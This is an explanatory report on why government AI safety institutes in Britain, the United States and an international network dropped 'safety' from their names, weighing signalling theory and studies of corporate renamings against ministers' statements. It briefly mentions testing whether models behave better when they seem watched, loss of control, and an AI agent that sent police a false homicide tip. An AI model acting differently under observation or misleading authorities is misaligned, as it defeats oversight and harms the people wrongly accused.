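# Renaming government AI safety bodies: security, evaluation and measurement in place of "safety"

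## The renamed bodies and the words in their names

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and a year later nine countries and the European Union formed an international network of these institutes and similar government offices. Since February 2025, several of these bodies have dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's institute replaced it with "security". The American institute first used "standards and innovation" and then "super intelligence", and the network now uses "measurement, evaluation and science".

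It is harder to tell whether the work changed along with the names, because a minister can rename an office without changing its projects, and vice versa.

### What the institutes do and why governments founded them

Staff get access to a model, often before the public does, and try to find out what it can do that might hurt people. They test whether it could talk a novice through making a nerve agent or break into a company's network on its own, and whether it behaves better when it seems to be under test. They report the results to ministers and to the developer, and publish some of them. Much of their other work is research on testing itself, because a model's answers vary from run to run and with the wording of a question, and in 2023 nobody had settled how many runs, which questions or whose grading would be good enough.

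An institute normally has no power to demand a model from a developer or block its release. Developers take part by agreement. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency within the Department of Commerce, still says that companies join pre-release testing of American models "on a voluntary basis".

Governments wanted AI safety bodies because in 2023 nearly all the people best able to test a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable, worked for the company that had built it. That spring Rishi Sunak's government in Britain set up a Foundation Model Taskforce, soon chaired by the investor Ian Hogarth, to build some of that skill inside the state. By September it was called the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November Sunak hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including China, signed a declaration on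 the risks of frontier AI, and several leading developers agreed that governments should take part in testing their models. The taskforce became a permanent AI Safety Institute at the same time. The Biden administration announced an American institute that week and placed it inside NIST.

The word "safety" was broad enough to cover the signatories' concerns in the Bletchley declaration, which included cyber-attacks, biotechnology, models that escape their developers' control, bias and privacy. A narrower word would have left some of these out.

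In February 2024 NIST added the AI Safety Institute Consortium, through which companies, universities and others could advise on measurement standards. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, it started with about 200 partners and grew to about 280, though NIST has published no record of its meetings or results.

On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, governments released the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, in which they agreed to bring their institutes together. On 21 November, in San Francisco, ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network): Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

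In its mission statement the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called its members "technical organisations" that aim to advance AI safety, explain the risks of advanced systems to governments and the public, and suggest ways to reduce them. The members chose four areas for joint work:

- research on risks and capabilities;
- common practices for testing, including joint tests;
- shared ways of interpreting test results;
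- bringing in countries at every level of development.

Each of the four is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The Network is a forum for comparing methods and has no authority over its members.

### Who renamed what

The table includes the two earlier changes in the British body's name, because the word "safety" itself arrived through a renaming.

| Date | Old name | New name | Who decided |
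|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce (UK) | Frontier AI Taskforce | UK government |
| November 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | AI Safety Institute | UK government under Rishi Sunak |
| 14 February 2025 | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | Peter Kyle, UK technology secretary |
| 3 June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Howard Lutnick, US commerce secretary, "under the direction of President Trump" |
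| Early December 2025 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | The Network's members, in San Diego |
| 29 May 2026 | AI Safety Institute Consortium (US) | NIST AI Consortium | NIST, on a recommendation in the White House's AI Action Plan |
| Autumn 2026, in use by 12 October | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Probably a consequence of President Trump's order of 29 September |

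The British change is the best documented. Kyle announced it in Munich, and the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gives the date and the risks he had in mind. The institute kept the initials AISI, which has made the change easier to miss in casual use.

The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published on 9 December 2025, reports that the Network decided to change its name at a meeting the week before, alongside the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Some accounts wrongly date the change to February 2026. The Network kept the same ten members it had at its launch, and Britain became its coordinator.

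The unit inside NIST, called "the US centre" here because it has had three names, is a messier case. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gives its second name and lists its duties. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), a page dated 4 June from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), puts Lutnick's announcement on Tuesday, which was 3 June.

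On 29 May 2025, five days before the announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the administration was about to adopt a name that kept the word "safety". One of the sources had seen an early draft of the press release, which listed largely the same responsibilities as before. That list may have changed along with the title. Still, if the report was right, officials decided to drop "safety" very late, which makes it less likely that they first worked out a new mission and then looked for a name to fit it.

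The exact date of the third name is unclear. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump signed an executive order, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", except in statutes and documents already issued. It does not mention the US centre. A Reuters report of 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, uses the new name without comment, and in November the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* noted that the centre had carried its previous name "until recently". The order probably caused the change, but this is an inference.

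The new name puts innovation ahead of standards, whereas simply replacing "AI" with "SI" in the old one would have given "Center for SI Standards and Innovation". The letters "AI" remain in CAISSI, but they now stand for "Advancing Innovation". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's own web page, still links to an assessment of a Chinese model under the label "CAISI".

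MeriTalk, a news outlet on US government technology, dates the consortium's new name to 29 May 2026 and its original announcement to February 2024. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* dates its founding by NIST to 2023, probably because NIST first called for members that November.

### What the four words mean

The institutes originally used "safety" to mean preventing harm from AI, whatever its source. That included accidents, deliberate misuse, social harms such as discrimination, and the loss of human control over a system. "Security" means protection against hostile actors who attack AI systems or use them to attack others, and governments often use the word to mean national security.

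"Evaluation" and "measurement" describe work without specifying which harm the work is about. An evaluation tests what a model can do, or how it behaves, against a stated question or standard. Measurement is the set of methods that make such results valid, repeatable and comparable. A measurement scientist checks whether a score would come out the same next week and whether it reflects the ability the test's designers meant to test, and may never ask whether the model is dangerous.

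A single test can fall under safety, security, evaluation and measurement. To find out whether a model helps people make a pathogen, evaluators might ask it the practical questions that laboratory workers tend to get stuck on and have virologists grade the answers. Or they might give two groups of volunteers the same task, one with the model and one with only a search engine, and compare how far each group gets. This is safety work because an outbreak is harmful whether it is deliberate or accidental. It is security work because the test's designers have a hostile user in mind. It is an evaluation because it tries to answer a specific question about a specific model. It also depends on measurement, since the result is worth little unless two virologists grade the same answer alike and a second run gives roughly the same score.

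In a test for biased hiring advice, evaluators send the model pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and ask whom to interview. If the name changes the advice, people lose jobs because of it, which is a safety problem in the broad sense. The test is also plainly an evaluation, and the measurement may be more demanding than in the pathogen case, because the effect can be small and take many pairs to detect. But "security" does not fit, because there is no hostile actor. The UK government drew the same line when it announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

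Loss of control is hard to classify as a security problem because it may involve no attacker. The Associated Press mentions an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks without step-by-step prompting, that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. If nobody told it to, that is a safety failure with no attacker. Such cases can still count as security problems if the model itself is treated as the hostile party, as some researchers who work on controlling AI systems already do. So the staff of a "security" institute can keep studying loss of control or stop without contradicting the name.

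Officials stretch the word "security" in other directions too. Kyle's examples of AI risks "with security implications" were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The last two are ordinary crimes, which few people would call national security matters. In the list of duties from the US Department of Commerce, "security" covers three different kinds of work: making AI systems harder to attack, checking whether they could help someone attack the country, and looking for hidden backdoors in foreign models.

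Xiangyu Qi, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that AI safety and AI security developed separately and that each field still defines the terms in its own way. They start from the discovery that an attacker can undo a model's safety training with a cleverly written prompt, so that a gap in security becomes a failure of safety. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Zhiqiang Lin, Huan Sun and Ness Shroff (2025) try to draw a firmer boundary and give each field its own research agenda, but they also find that a breach in one can cause a failure in the other. Neither paper supports treating the words as synonyms, but the links they describe make it hard to believe that an institute could do one kind of work well and ignore the other.

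"Measurement" is a much broader term than "security", as the renamed consortium's six task groups show. One deals with chemical and biological security and another has "bias effects" in its title, and both fit under measurement. ExecutiveGov describes the bias group as a joint effort with the research agency of the US intelligence services to make language models usable for intelligence analysis. The group works on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and system vulnerabilities, so its title could mislead readers who expect it to deal mainly with discrimination, such as against job applicants.

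The American names also include "standards", "innovation" and "superintelligence". Standards are written specifications that companies can follow, and NIST has long worked on them. Innovation is an aim for industry, and neither word refers to a harm. "Superintelligence" has a settled meaning among researchers, who use it for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* points out. In Trump's order, the term for now covers exactly the technologies that the existing statute calls artificial intelligence, and the president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a new legal definition. The centre's third name is therefore no reason to think that its staff have turned to superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

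### What disappears in translation

Part of this argument depends on English having separate words for "safety" and "security". French uses *sécurité* both for road safety (*sécurité routière*) and in the name of the United Nations Security Council (*Conseil de sécurité*). Chinese uses *anquan* in the terms for both food safety and national security. A headline saying that Britain's AI Safety Institute has become its AI Security Institute can end up with the same name twice when translated into ordinary French or Chinese, unless the translator adds an explanation.

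The Canadian government calls its institute the Canadian AI Safety Institute in English and uses *sécurité* in the French name. The institute's English initials are the same as those of the second American name.

Speakers of both languages can make the distinction when they need to. French has a second word, *sûreté*, but its meaning depends on the field. Nuclear engineers use it for protection against accidents, while people in aviation use it for protection against attack and use *sécurité* for protection against accidents. Chinese writers usually add a qualifier, as in the terms for functional safety and information security.

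Because of the overlap, if a French or Chinese official shows little reaction to the British renaming, that may reflect vocabulary as much as policy. But the Network's change and the first American one are as clear in French and Chinese as in English, because "measurement", "evaluation", "standards" and "innovation" all have ordinary equivalents in both languages.

### Two ways to read a new name

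On the tracking reading, a new name reflected a real change in a body's work, so its duties, published tests and spending should have shifted toward the work the new word describes at roughly the same time. On the signalling reading, officials chose the new name to send a message to an audience, and the work stayed much the same.

The audience mentioned most often is a sceptical government that treats "AI safety" as a pretext for regulation or censorship, chiefly the US administration since January 2025. Other audiences are possible, because an institute depends on companies for access to models, on a finance ministry for money and on the security services for expertise, and any of these may prefer one word to another.

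This is also a weakness in the signalling reading. Almost every new name will please somebody, so finding someone who was pleased afterwards proves little. The reading is convincing only if one can identify the audience, show that the people who chose the name had reason to care about that audience, and show that the work did not change.

Both readings can be partly true of one case, and the British case seems to have been like this from the first day. In the same press release, the UK government announced a new team on criminal misuse, to work with the Home office (Britain's interior ministry), and quoted Kyle's assurance that the institute's work "won't change". The new team was a change, though a small one relative to the whole institute. Hogarth, by then the institute's chair, said the focus had been on security from the start, which doesn't fit neatly with either reading. If he was right,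 the new name was more accurate than the old one but didn't reflect any change in the work.

A name chosen for effect can change the work later, because it influences who applies to an institute and which problems other departments send it. A renaming that looked like a signal in the first month might therefore look like tracking two years later.

The American change of autumn 2026 comes closest to a pure relabelling. The president's order applied to the whole executive branch, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office that November under the same policy. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, the department expects the office's existing programmes to continue unchanged. The change was also aimed at a domestic audience. Hindustan Times describes the order as an attempt to improve the public's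 view of AI, at a time when 71% of respondents in a Quinnipiac University poll wanted stricter guardrails on it. The unpopular word this time was "AI"; distrust of "safety" cannot explain the change, because that word had already been dropped from the US centre's name sixteen months earlier.

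## What signalling theory and studies of other renamings predict

Renaming an office costs a government little, and the new name is weak evidence that the office's work has changed if the government would have picked it anyway. Economists have studied versions of this problem since the 1970s, often with job applicants as the example. Sociologists have looked at organisations whose outward form has little to do with their daily work, and finance researchers have measured what happened to firms and investment funds that took fashionable names.

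### When costless words carry information

Economists use "cheap talk" for messages that people can send without effort or expense, that bind nobody and that the listener cannot check. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses a hiring example to show that such messages can still inform the listener. A company has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and does not know whether an applicant, Sally, has high or low ability. If the undemanding job would bore an able Sally and the demanding job would overwhelm a less able one, she has no reason to lie, and the company can simply ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability in either case, and the company will learn nothing from the claim.

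Most real speakers are somewhere in between, wanting to exaggerate but only up to a point. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) found that such a speaker can still communicate, though only in rough categories, and that under its assumptions the listener learns more when the two sides' interests are closer.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a game theory course at MIT, works through the simplest version of their model, which shows why. The truth is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and the speaker wants the listener to believe a value 0.1 higher than the truth. The listener can't take exact claims at face value, because the speaker would inflate them. Two broad claims, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", do work. A listener who hears the first assumes the average of that range, 0.15, and one who hears the second assumes 0.65. A speaker whose true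 value is exactly 0.3 wants the listener to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both, so she has no preference. Speakers with lower values prefer the low claim and speakers with higher values prefer the high one, so nobody gains by lying. If *b* is the amount by which the speaker wants to exaggerate, the dividing line falls at 1/2 − 2*b*. It reaches zero at *b* = 1/4, and beyond that no claim carries any information.

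An institute's name can describe its work only roughly, because security work can take up any share of its effort but a minister has only a few words to choose from. If the minister wants to exaggerate that share only slightly, outsiders can still learn something from the word "security", because an institute that did almost no security work would not use it. If a powerful ally rewards the word heavily enough, every institute will adopt it and outsiders will learn nothing from it.

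A public name also reaches several audiences at once. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a speaker addressing two listeners who will each act on what they hear. For instance, a firm wants the agency that rates its bonds to think profits are high and its union to think they are low. Neither would believe the firm in private, but a public claim can be credible because a lie that helps the firm with one listener hurts it with the other. However, the speaker may have so much to gain by misleading one listener that the other can no longer trust a public statement she would have believed in private.

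When a British minister drops "safety" to please Washington, companies, researchers and European governments also see the change, and some of them valued the old name. The new name is more believable if losing their goodwill would hurt the minister, but less believable if Washington's reaction matters far more to the minister than theirs.

Vagueness is another way to deal with two audiences. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with one promotion to give and two candidates, each of whom will leave if she learns the other will get it. By revealing nothing, the boss may keep both. "Measurement, evaluation and science" could work the same way for the Network, since a government worried about loss of control and one that dislikes the subject can each assume the members do the work it favours.

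### What a costly signal adds

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Spence asked how employers can learn anything from applicants who all have reason to oversell themselves. In his example, one group of workers is twice as productive as the other, and the employer cannot tell them apart. Education does not make anyone more productive here, but the less productive group needs twice as much money and effort to get the same amount of it.

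Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. That education costs a less productive worker 1.5, which would leave her with 0.5, so she does better to skip it and earn 1. It costs a more productive worker only 0.75, which leaves her with 1.25, so she gets it. The employer's belief that educated applicants are more productive is therefore correct. Any threshold between 1 and 2 has the same effect.

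The example depends on education being a greater burden for one group than for the other. If it were the same burden for everyone, both groups would make the same choice and the employer could not use it to tell them apart. A new name fails Spence's condition by itself, because adopting one is equally easy whether or not the body's work has changed. Moving money between teams comes closer to meeting the condition, because a body that still wants to run its old projects loses something by giving up their budget, while a body that has already dropped them does not.

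Spence also points out that a signal can be informative about one kind of ability and useless for another. Heavy spending on cyber-attack tests would be good evidence that an institute takes security seriously, but poor evidence that it had stopped studying discrimination, because a growing budget can pay for both.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) divides the costly signals that national leaders send into two types. A leader who mobilises troops sinks costs, because she pays for the mobilisation whatever happens next. A leader who makes a public threat or promise ties her hands, because voters at home may punish her if she does not follow through. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces the idea of tied hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who in the 1950s was looking for ways to make American threats of war credible. *International Institutions*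 (Martin, 2010) applies the same distinction to international bodies, which governments may use either to commit themselves or to send a costly signal.

An institute that builds a classified laboratory signals commitment by spending money it can't recover. A minister who announces that an institute will no longer study biased algorithms commits herself a little, because journalists can quote her when the institute next publishes a paper on bias. The institute's name may also commit her to some extent. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and verifiable claims as two ends of a continuum, and the name of an institute that publishes its tests falls between them, since anybody can compare the name with the publications. However, "security" and "measurement" are so broad that few publications would contradict them, so a minister who chooses either name risks little embarrassment.

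Reputation may matter more for governments than for the job applicants in Spence's model, who are assumed to enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. Governments deal with one another for decades, so a minister has some reason to choose an accurate name even when an inaccurate one would have no bad consequences this year.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe any real case.

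In a hypothetical group of 100 governments, each with an AI safety institute, 50 of the institutes have shifted their work toward security. Governments rename 90% of the institutes that have shifted. They also rename 60% of those that have not, because an important ally likes the new word. This gives 45 renamings with a shift and 30 without. A reader who sees a new name should therefore put the chance of a shift at 45 out of 75, or 60%, which is only ten points higher than the 50% they should assume before seeing it.

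Now suppose that a government can rename the institute only if it also moves a large part of the budget. Only 10% of governments whose work has not shifted go ahead, because the rest would rather keep the old name than move the money. There are still 45 renamings with a shift, but only 5 without, so the chance that a renaming reflects a shift is 90%.

| | Renaming is cheap | Renaming requires moving budget |
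|---|---|---|
| Renamings after a shift | 45 | 45 |
| Renamings without a shift | 30 | 5 |
| Chance of a shift, given a new name | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of a shift, given the old name | 20% | 10% |

The reader applies Bayes' rule by multiplying her starting odds by the ratio of the two renaming rates. That ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 when renaming is easy and 0.9/0.1 = 9 when it is difficult. If she had started at 20% because institutes seldom change course, an easy renaming would raise her estimate to 27% and a difficult one would raise it to 69%.

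Pressure from the ally raises the second rate, which is how often governments without a shift rename their institutes. If that rate also reached 90%, the ratio would be 1 and the reader's estimate would stay at 50%. These governments would be like the applicant who wants the better job whatever her ability.

The last row of the table shows that when renaming is easy, the reader's estimate of the chance that a government's work has shifted falls from 50% to 20% if the government keeps the old name. This change is three times as large as the one a new name produces. In principle, then, we could learn more from the bodies that kept "safety" than from those that dropped it. But this assumes that nearly every government whose work has shifted will change the name, and real governments may keep an outdated one out of inertia.

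Such rates would be hard to estimate for AI safety institutes because there are about a dozen bodies, the same American administration renamed one of them twice, and their governments watch one another closely.

### Changing the form and protecting the work

Signalling theory is mostly about what outsiders can infer, whereas Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, look inside the organisation. They separate its formal structure, meaning its offices, positions, programmes and stated goals, from what its staff do from day to day. They argue that many organisations adopt an office or a programme because the law, public opinion or the professions treat it as a mark of a proper organisation, whether or not it helps anyone do the job. Earlier theorists had mostly assumed that formal structure exists to coordinate the work. One of Meyer and Rowan's examples is that organisations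 set up safety programmes once safety becomes an accepted public concern.

Conforming in this way brings legitimacy and resources, but the accepted form often gets in the way of efficient work. So organisations change their formal structure to satisfy outsiders and protect the work from the change. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling. Organisations also inspect less and rely on everyone's good faith, which helps the gap between structure and work last, because close inspection would expose it.

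Decoupling would mean that a renamed institute uses its new name on its reports but keeps running the same tests. The motive need not be cynical, since a director who thinks the tests are valuable might accept a name she dislikes to stop ministers from cutting them.

The theory also suggests caution about treating new teams or written goals as stronger evidence of change than a new name. These are also part of the formal structure, so a new unit with "security" in its title may be as ceremonial as the new name. Showing otherwise would take staff numbers and finished work. The paper is theoretical, so it explains how unchanged work could continue under a new name but doesn't estimate how often this happens.

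### Firms and funds that took fashionable names

*A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) studied companies that changed to Internet-related "dotcom" names during the boom of the late 1990s. Over the ten days around the announcement, their shares gained about 74 percentage points more than the researchers would have expected without it, and the study found no sign that the gain reversed afterwards. The effect was similar for companies that did a lot of business on the Internet and companies that did very little.

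A new name can also announce a plan, so this result doesn't prove that investors fell for a word. A company with no online business in the week it became a ".com" might have been about to start one, and investors might have been betting on that. *What's in a name.com?* (Lee, 2001) gives this view some support. It compared purely cosmetic name changes with changes that came alongside other strategic investments, and found that share prices rose significantly more in the second group. The two results are compatible, because the first study sorted companies by how involved they were with the Internet and Lee sorted them by what else they did when they changed the name. Lee's results partly fit Spence's theory, since investors paid more for a name with costly moves behind it, but they still paid something for the name alone.

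The fashion for ".com" names reversed after the crash of 2000. *Name Changes*, Rau's summary of his research with several co-authors, reports that companies that removed ".com" from their names earned abnormal returns of about 64% over the sixty days around the announcement. Investors had earlier rewarded companies for adding it, so its value depended on investors' mood. The British government similarly adopted "safety" in a 2023 renaming and dropped it in another in 2025.

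Mutual funds provide a better test, because a researcher can compare a fund's name with its holdings. *Changing Names with Style* (Cooper, Gulen and Rau, 2005) examined funds that renamed themselves after an investment style that was doing well. In the following year, these funds took in more money than would normally have come in, by an average of about 28% of their assets, but their performance did not improve. The extra money was about the same whether or not a fund's holdings matched its new name.

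Rau adds that the renamings came in waves and that the funds tended to have an excess outflow of about 5% in the year before the change. (His summary gives the later inflow as 30%, apparently because it also counts funds that dropped an unfashionable style.) The typical renamed fund was therefore under some pressure, which makes it a closer match for an institute facing an unfriendly government than a thriving fund would be.

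American regulators later introduced a rule against misleading fund names. Espenlaub, ul Haq and Khurshed (2017) found that name changes made for no fundamental reason remained widespread after the rule. These superficial changes attracted money, although the renamed funds underperformed as a group and investors did not get lower fees. No comparable rule requires the name of a government AI institute to match its work.

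The fund result matters most for the renamed institutes. If an audience responds equally well to a new name with or without a matching internal change, we can't use its response to infer whether that change happened (a ratio of 1, in the terms of the worked example).

### Where the comparison with investors fails

Funds have many investors, and a lot of them spend little time on each decision. An institute's audience is a handful of governments and companies, some of which run joint tests with its staff. They can ask what the institute does, so they should be harder to fool with a new name. But a politician who reacts to the name may never speak to the officials who run the tests.

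A sceptical government may also object to the word "safety" itself. If it regards "AI safety" as its opponents' slogan, an ally who drops the phrase is making a concession, which has value even if both sides know that the work is the same. Models of hidden information do not describe this case well, because the government responds to the concession, whereas investors respond to a fund's new name because they believe it describes the fund's holdings.

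The American renamings differ again, because the sceptical government chose the names itself. If the names were signals, they must have been meant for someone else, such as companies, Congress, voters or the centre's own staff.

Economists' models also treat the hidden fact as settled before the speaker says anything. Sally's ability doesn't depend on what she tells the company. But a new name can change an institute's later work, and the worked example doesn't account for a shift that the renaming caused.

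Investors who put money into a renamed fund are responding to its name, but an institute gets its budget from the government that named it, so a larger budget could be a reward for the new name or part of the same decision. How the institute divides its budget is more useful evidence. If it moves money from one kind of work to another, it has done something similar to a mutual fund that changes its holdings.

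### What each reading predicts

| Evidence | Tracking reading | Signalling reading |
|---|---|---|
| Mandates | The body gains duties that fit the new word and loses duties that do not | Officials reword the list, and the same tasks remain under new labels |
| Tests and research | The mix of topics shifts around the time of the renaming, and by more than at bodies that kept their names | The mix continues on its earlier path |
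| Money and staff | Money and posts move from one kind of work to another | The total may rise or fall, but its division stays much the same |
| Intended audience | No particular response to the name; partners react to changes in the work | Officials had a particular audience in mind and expected it to care, whatever happened to the work |

The rows do not deserve equal weight. Officials can rewrite a mandate almost as easily as a name. A shift in testing, staffing or funding is harder to fake, because tests take months of skilled labour and posts or money given to one team are not available to another. The audience's response is the weakest evidence. A warm response fits both readings, as the fund studies suggest, and a cold one does not refute the signalling reading, because officials can send a signal that fails.

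Timing helps to separate the readings, if we allow for delay, since a report published a month after a renaming describes work that began under the old name. If the new name tracked a shift in the work, some signs of that shift, such as job advertisements and project plans, should date from before the announcement or close to it. If the name changed the work, the shift should come later and build gradually as new people arrive.

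A change in the technology could produce the same pattern as a change in policy. When models get much better at breaking into computer networks, any competent testing body will spend more time on cyber-attacks, whatever its name. An increase in security work at a renamed institute supports the view that the name tracks a change in policy only if it exceeds the increase at institutes that kept "safety" in their names. A decline in other work, such as research on bias, would be stronger evidence, because better hacking tools are a reason to cut that work only if money or staff are short.

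## What ministers said and how sceptical governments responded

Governments gave official reasons for each new name, though this took little more effort than choosing the name. The reasons are still useful evidence, because an announcement often shows which audience its writers had in mind.

### From Paris to Munich

France held the AI Action Summit, a successor to the meetings at Bletchley and in Seoul, on 10 and 11 February 2025. The American vice-president, JD Vance, spoke on the second day. According to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*, he told the other leaders that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety".

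The rest of the speech shows why Vance objected to the word "safety". *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (lmmx, 2025) provides a fuller but unofficial text, which a language model has tidied. Vance objects to European rules on misinformation, which he regards as censorship, and to image generators that drew George Washington as a Black man, which he takes as a sign of ideology in the models. He suspects large companies of asking for safety rules to protect their own position. He also warns foreign governments against tightening the rules on American technology firms. He speaks much more favourably about security, and promises to protect American models and chips from theft and to keep hostile governments from acquiring dangerous AI.

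Vance did not reject safety outright. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, quotes his caveat that his approach did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". But his remarks implied fairly clearly that a government that wanted to keep testing American models and stay friendly with Washington should avoid the topics of speech and bias, avoid anything that looked like regulation, and talk about criminals and hostile states.

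Sixty countries signed the summit's closing statement, which promised an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI. Britain and the United States did not, possibly for different reasons. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a British spokesperson says the government agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little about national security. The Americans gave no reasons. According to Law Gazette, the two governments refused on opposing grounds, since Britain apparently found the statement too vague. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions wide speculation that the Americans disliked the language on diversity and inclusion.

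When reporters asked whether Britain was following Washington, a Downing Street spokesman replied, "This isn't about the US," according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). Asked about upsetting France, a spokesman also said that the government had always seen the need "to ensure safety is baked into AI from the outset". The comments came on Tuesday, and on Friday Kyle removed the word "safety" from the institute's name.

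Kyle spoke at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of foreign and defence ministers, on the same day as Vance. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he answered nearly every complaint Vance had made in Paris. He said that the institute's staff "are not looking into freedom of speech" or deciding what counts as bias, that their testing is "not a barrier to market access", and that American companies "have shown the lead in taking security risks seriously". Kyle also told the institute to test models from every country and promised to share the results with allies, though not with the public. This would have appealed to Americans worried about DeepSeek, the Chinese developer he mentioned at the start of his speech.

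In one passage that does not fit this pattern, Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI systems "would be catastrophic" and that governments had to avoid it "at all costs". Vance had said nothing similar in Paris, and if Kyle had wanted only to please Vance, he would probably have left the passage out.

The resemblance between the two speeches does not prove that Kyle was replying to Vance. Kyle's announcement also included the criminal misuse team, a partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory and an agreement between the government and the AI company Anthropic. Officials could hardly have arranged all of that in the three days between the speeches, so they had probably chosen the name before Vance spoke. But they could already tell what the new administration thought, because Trump had revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January, his first day back in office.

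Kyle presented the new name as his own decision. Downing Street denied American influence on the summit statement, but that denial didn't cover the name. The official British accounts therefore don't establish whether somebody in Washington, the companies or the security services suggested the name first.

### Kyle's accounts of what had changed

On 24 February, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah about the change. Onwurah chairs the House of Commons committee that scrutinises his department. Kyle also explained the change to Parliament that day in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025). Including the press release and the Munich speech, the government gave four official accounts in ten days, and they differ in relevant ways.

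| Account | The institute's earlier work | Bias and free speech | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, press release, 14 February | "won't change", but has a "renewed focus" | The institute "will not focus" on them | Not mentioned |
| Kyle, Munich speech, 14 February | The new name fits what most people would expect the institute to do | Staff "are not looking into" free speech | "must be avoided at all costs" |
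| Kyle, letter, 24 February | The new name "better reflects" its focus | The institute "will not focus" on them; other programmes will | Risks may come "from the models themselves" |
| Kyle, written statement, 24 February | The team has "always focussed on" these priorities | Its work "doesn't centre on" them | Risks may come "from the models themselves" |

In the press release, the UK government announced that national security and protection from crime "will become founding principles" of its approach to AI "from today". Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament that they "will continue to be a driving principle". He was describing as a continuation what the press release had announced as new, although both statements concerned the same institute and the same decision.

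"Won't change" and "renewed focus" are compatible if the institute kept all its projects and added some, such as the criminal misuse team's. The partnership with the defence laboratory is less clear, because Kyle said in Munich that the institute "will collaborate" with it but told Onwurah that the two already "collaborate closely". Either the collaboration began very quickly or he had announced an existing arrangement as a new one.

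In a television interview reported by Brooksl, Kyle gave a simpler explanation, saying he was changing the name because "I want to be honest with the public about the work we're actually doing". Since taking office six or seven months earlier, he had watched the institute test whether new models could help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Hogarth had said much the same in the press release.

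The claim that the team had "always" had these priorities is too strong, however. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, points out that Sunak's government had also asked the institute to study harms to society. The institute had invited applications for research grants on the manipulation of public opinion and on bias in AI used by transport and emergency services. Such projects may have been a small part of the total, in which case "doesn't centre on" is a fair description. But they were not security work, so if the institute stopped funding them, its priorities did change.

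Meyer asked the government who would now watch for bias and had received no reply when his article appeared. Kyle partly answered the question in his letter to Onwurah, saying that his department was handling these matters through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helps develop remedies for discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, or ways to check that people adopt AI responsibly. He did not say that either programme would test frontier models for bias.

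The omission in the top right of the table also misled at least one reader. Meyer reasonably inferred from the press release that the institute "no longer appears to be focusing on potential for AI running amok". But in Munich, Kyle included loss of control in his list of current research, and he mentioned it again in both texts for Parliament. The change was much smaller than the press release alone suggested.

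Kyle had several audiences. The setting and the emphasis on American companies suggest one in Washington. The repeated statement that the new name matches public expectations, and the examples of fraud and child sexual abuse, suit British voters better. The promise that testing would not block innovation was reassuring to companies. Each audience could like the new name for a different reason, so we can't tell from the texts which one mattered most in the decision.

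### Lutnick's reasons, and a name from 2024

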